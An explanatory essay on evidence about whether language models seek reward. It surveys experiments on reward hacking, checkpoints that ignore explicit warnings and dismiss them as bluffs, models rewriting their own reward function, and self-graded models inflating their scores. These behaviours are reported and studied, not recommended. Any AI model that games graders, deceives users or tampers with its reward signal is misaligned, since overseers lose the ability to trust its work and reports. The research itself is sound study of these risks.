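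A model that writes about reward may not be seeking it. Turner points out that "reward" could be shorthand for doing well, or a phrase the model learned from texts about AI. The model could also be seeking reward as a means to another goal, or for its own sake. Long reasoning often moves between several guesses about the task's purpose, which makes it hard to tell which guess led to the action.

Reasoning that doesn't mention a grader is also ambiguous, because the model may still be aware of one. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned one. When Anthropic suppressed the internal representation of the grader in a later model, Claude Fable 5, the model earned less reward in training. The representation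 therefore affected behaviour, but the changes were mainly in style and presentation, and a model can be aware of a grader without trying to please it.

### Instructions against a reward hint

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* tests models with most of the scenario removed. For example, a prompt asks for an even number but also contains a stray block of text that indicates a reward for odd ones. The late o3 checkpoint followed the hint more often than either the early checkpoint or the released model. It also followed hints labelled "score" or "grade", but not those labelled as something to avoid, such as "cost" or "loss", so it was responding to the label's meaning and not merely copying a number that stood out.

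The late checkpoint sometimes followed the hint even when the prompt stated that doing so would be misaligned. It did the same when the prompt warned that a person would read its reasoning. In some of these cases, it decided that the warning was a bluff.

Commenters on the post disagree about the motive. One argues that a model with a hidden long-term goal would avoid such an obvious exploit because it reveals the model's misalignment, and so the checkpoint is probably motivated by reward on the current task. Another replies that the model may not expect exposure to have serious consequences, and that pursuing reward openly may have worked well throughout its training. This second commenter concludes that we can't tell what kind of reward-seeker the checkpoint is.

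### Habits and flexible pursuit

A trained model may also keep doing what a grader once rewarded without having any current belief about graders. In *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade*, the blogger nostalgebraist calls such habits *reward-instilled reflexes* and contrasts them with *flexible reward-pursuit*, which adapts to new information. Claude Fable 5, for example, has verbal mannerisms that may have pleased a grader in training. When a user says they are annoying, the model can agree and describe exactly why, but it usually keeps using them. A model that was flexibly trying to please the user would stop.

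The contrastive experiments test for this difference, since a fixed habit would not reverse when the model's beliefs about the grader did. The late o3 checkpoint's promise-breaking was clearly not a fixed habit. But this finding doesn't extend to everything a model learned from reward, and the same model could have both habits and flexible aims.

Nostalgebraist accepts that models adapt to what they believe a grader wants, but argues that they do so mainly in tasks that look graded. He finds that recent models mostly do what he means in ordinary use. One of the researchers who studied metagaming disputes how much weight this experience deserves, and replies that models also regularly exploit tests in everyday coding. Another commenter suggests that the important difference may be between short tasks with frequent human guidance and long tasks without it. Graded training tasks tend to be long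 and to lack human guidance, so an experiment would have to vary those two features separately from whether the task looks graded.

### Models that change their own reward

Changing a model's beliefs about what a grader rewards tests whether the model is sensitive to the reward function. Suppose the can robot learns that the counter has started to reward cups, and begins to collect cups. This would show that its behavior depends on what the counter rewards, but not that it would press the stuck key to get a 1 without collecting anything. None of the contrastive experiments offered the model a higher signal that the reward function had not awarded.

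An earlier experiment, run in 2024 by Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic, came closer. They trained language models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game, then gave them a new task in which they could rewrite their own reward function. Some models did so. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review, calls this striking because the models had not been trained to do it. Neither harmlessness training nor retraining the models not to game the earlier tasks eliminated the behaviour.

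The behaviour was rare, however. Turner counts 8 cases of a model modifying its reward function in about 33,000 trials. He takes this as support for his view, because the models nearly always left the reward function alone, though they could obviously edit it. The experiment shows that gaming can generalise to tampering, but it does not show that models generally prefer the reward signal. The review also warns that such a curriculum may not arise in ordinary training.

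In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues found that models which learned to exploit their graders in training could become misaligned in other situations too. This kind of generalisation is a side effect of rewarding exploits, and a model could show it without wanting reward. Schoen and Nitishinskaya ran some of the same tests on o3 from the capabilities run and found no misaligned behaviour. The two results don't contradict each other, because successful exploits had remained very rare during that run.

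*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) reports a more direct experiment. A model did a task and then graded its own answer. In one condition, that grade was its reward. In another, the model still graded itself, but its reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. When the grade was the reward, it quickly rose to nearly 1 while accuracy stayed low. The average grade exceeded the average accuracy by about 0.92 in summarisation and 0.20 in judging the sentiment of a text.

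The model controlled its reward signal only because the designers had made its self-grade the reward function. The policy-gradient formula also explains the result without assuming that the model wanted reward, since high grades received more reward than low ones and training therefore made them more likely. To show that the model had come to want reward, the researchers would need to test what it did when inflating its grade no longer increased its reward.

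### Turner's test

Turner's criteria for a counterexample to his prediction are stricter than the definition that Højmark and colleagues use. The model must reliably prefer the signal to the task, must have learned this preference in standard training, and must try to influence the signal itself. None of these experiments meets all three criteria:

| Experiment | Prefers the signal to the task | Standard training | Influences the signal itself |
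|---|---|---|---|
| Højmark and colleagues, o3 checkpoints | Not tested | Yes | No |
| *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* | Sometimes, in one artificial task | Yes | No |
| Denison and colleagues | Very rarely | No, a special curriculum | Yes |
| *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* | Not tested | No, the self-grade was the reward | Yes, by a route the designers provided |

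The criteria require a model to try to influence the signal itself, so they exclude a model that would lie, break promises and ignore its user to please a grader but wouldn't tamper with the grader. Such a model could do a great deal of harm without counting against Turner's prediction. The 87% result therefore matters for safety, even though it isn't evidence about whether models value the signal itself.

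Turner also predicted that a preference for the signal would come from stories in which clever AIs pursue reward, so a model that met all three criteria might still be imitating those stories. To produce evidence against this prediction, researchers would have to find the same preference in a model trained without text about AI, show that it survives the removal of stereotypes about reward-seeking AIs, or trace it to reinforcement learning alone.

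Giving copies of a model contrasting beliefs about the reward signal could help test whether the model prefers the signal to the task and tries to influence the signal. Suppose a model has time to edit a file containing its score or to finish its task, but not both. One copy has learned from documents that the training program reads its reward from this file, and another has learned that the file is only a display. If the first copy edited the file and the second finished the task, the difference would have to come from their beliefs about the signal, because the grader would reward the same work in both cases.
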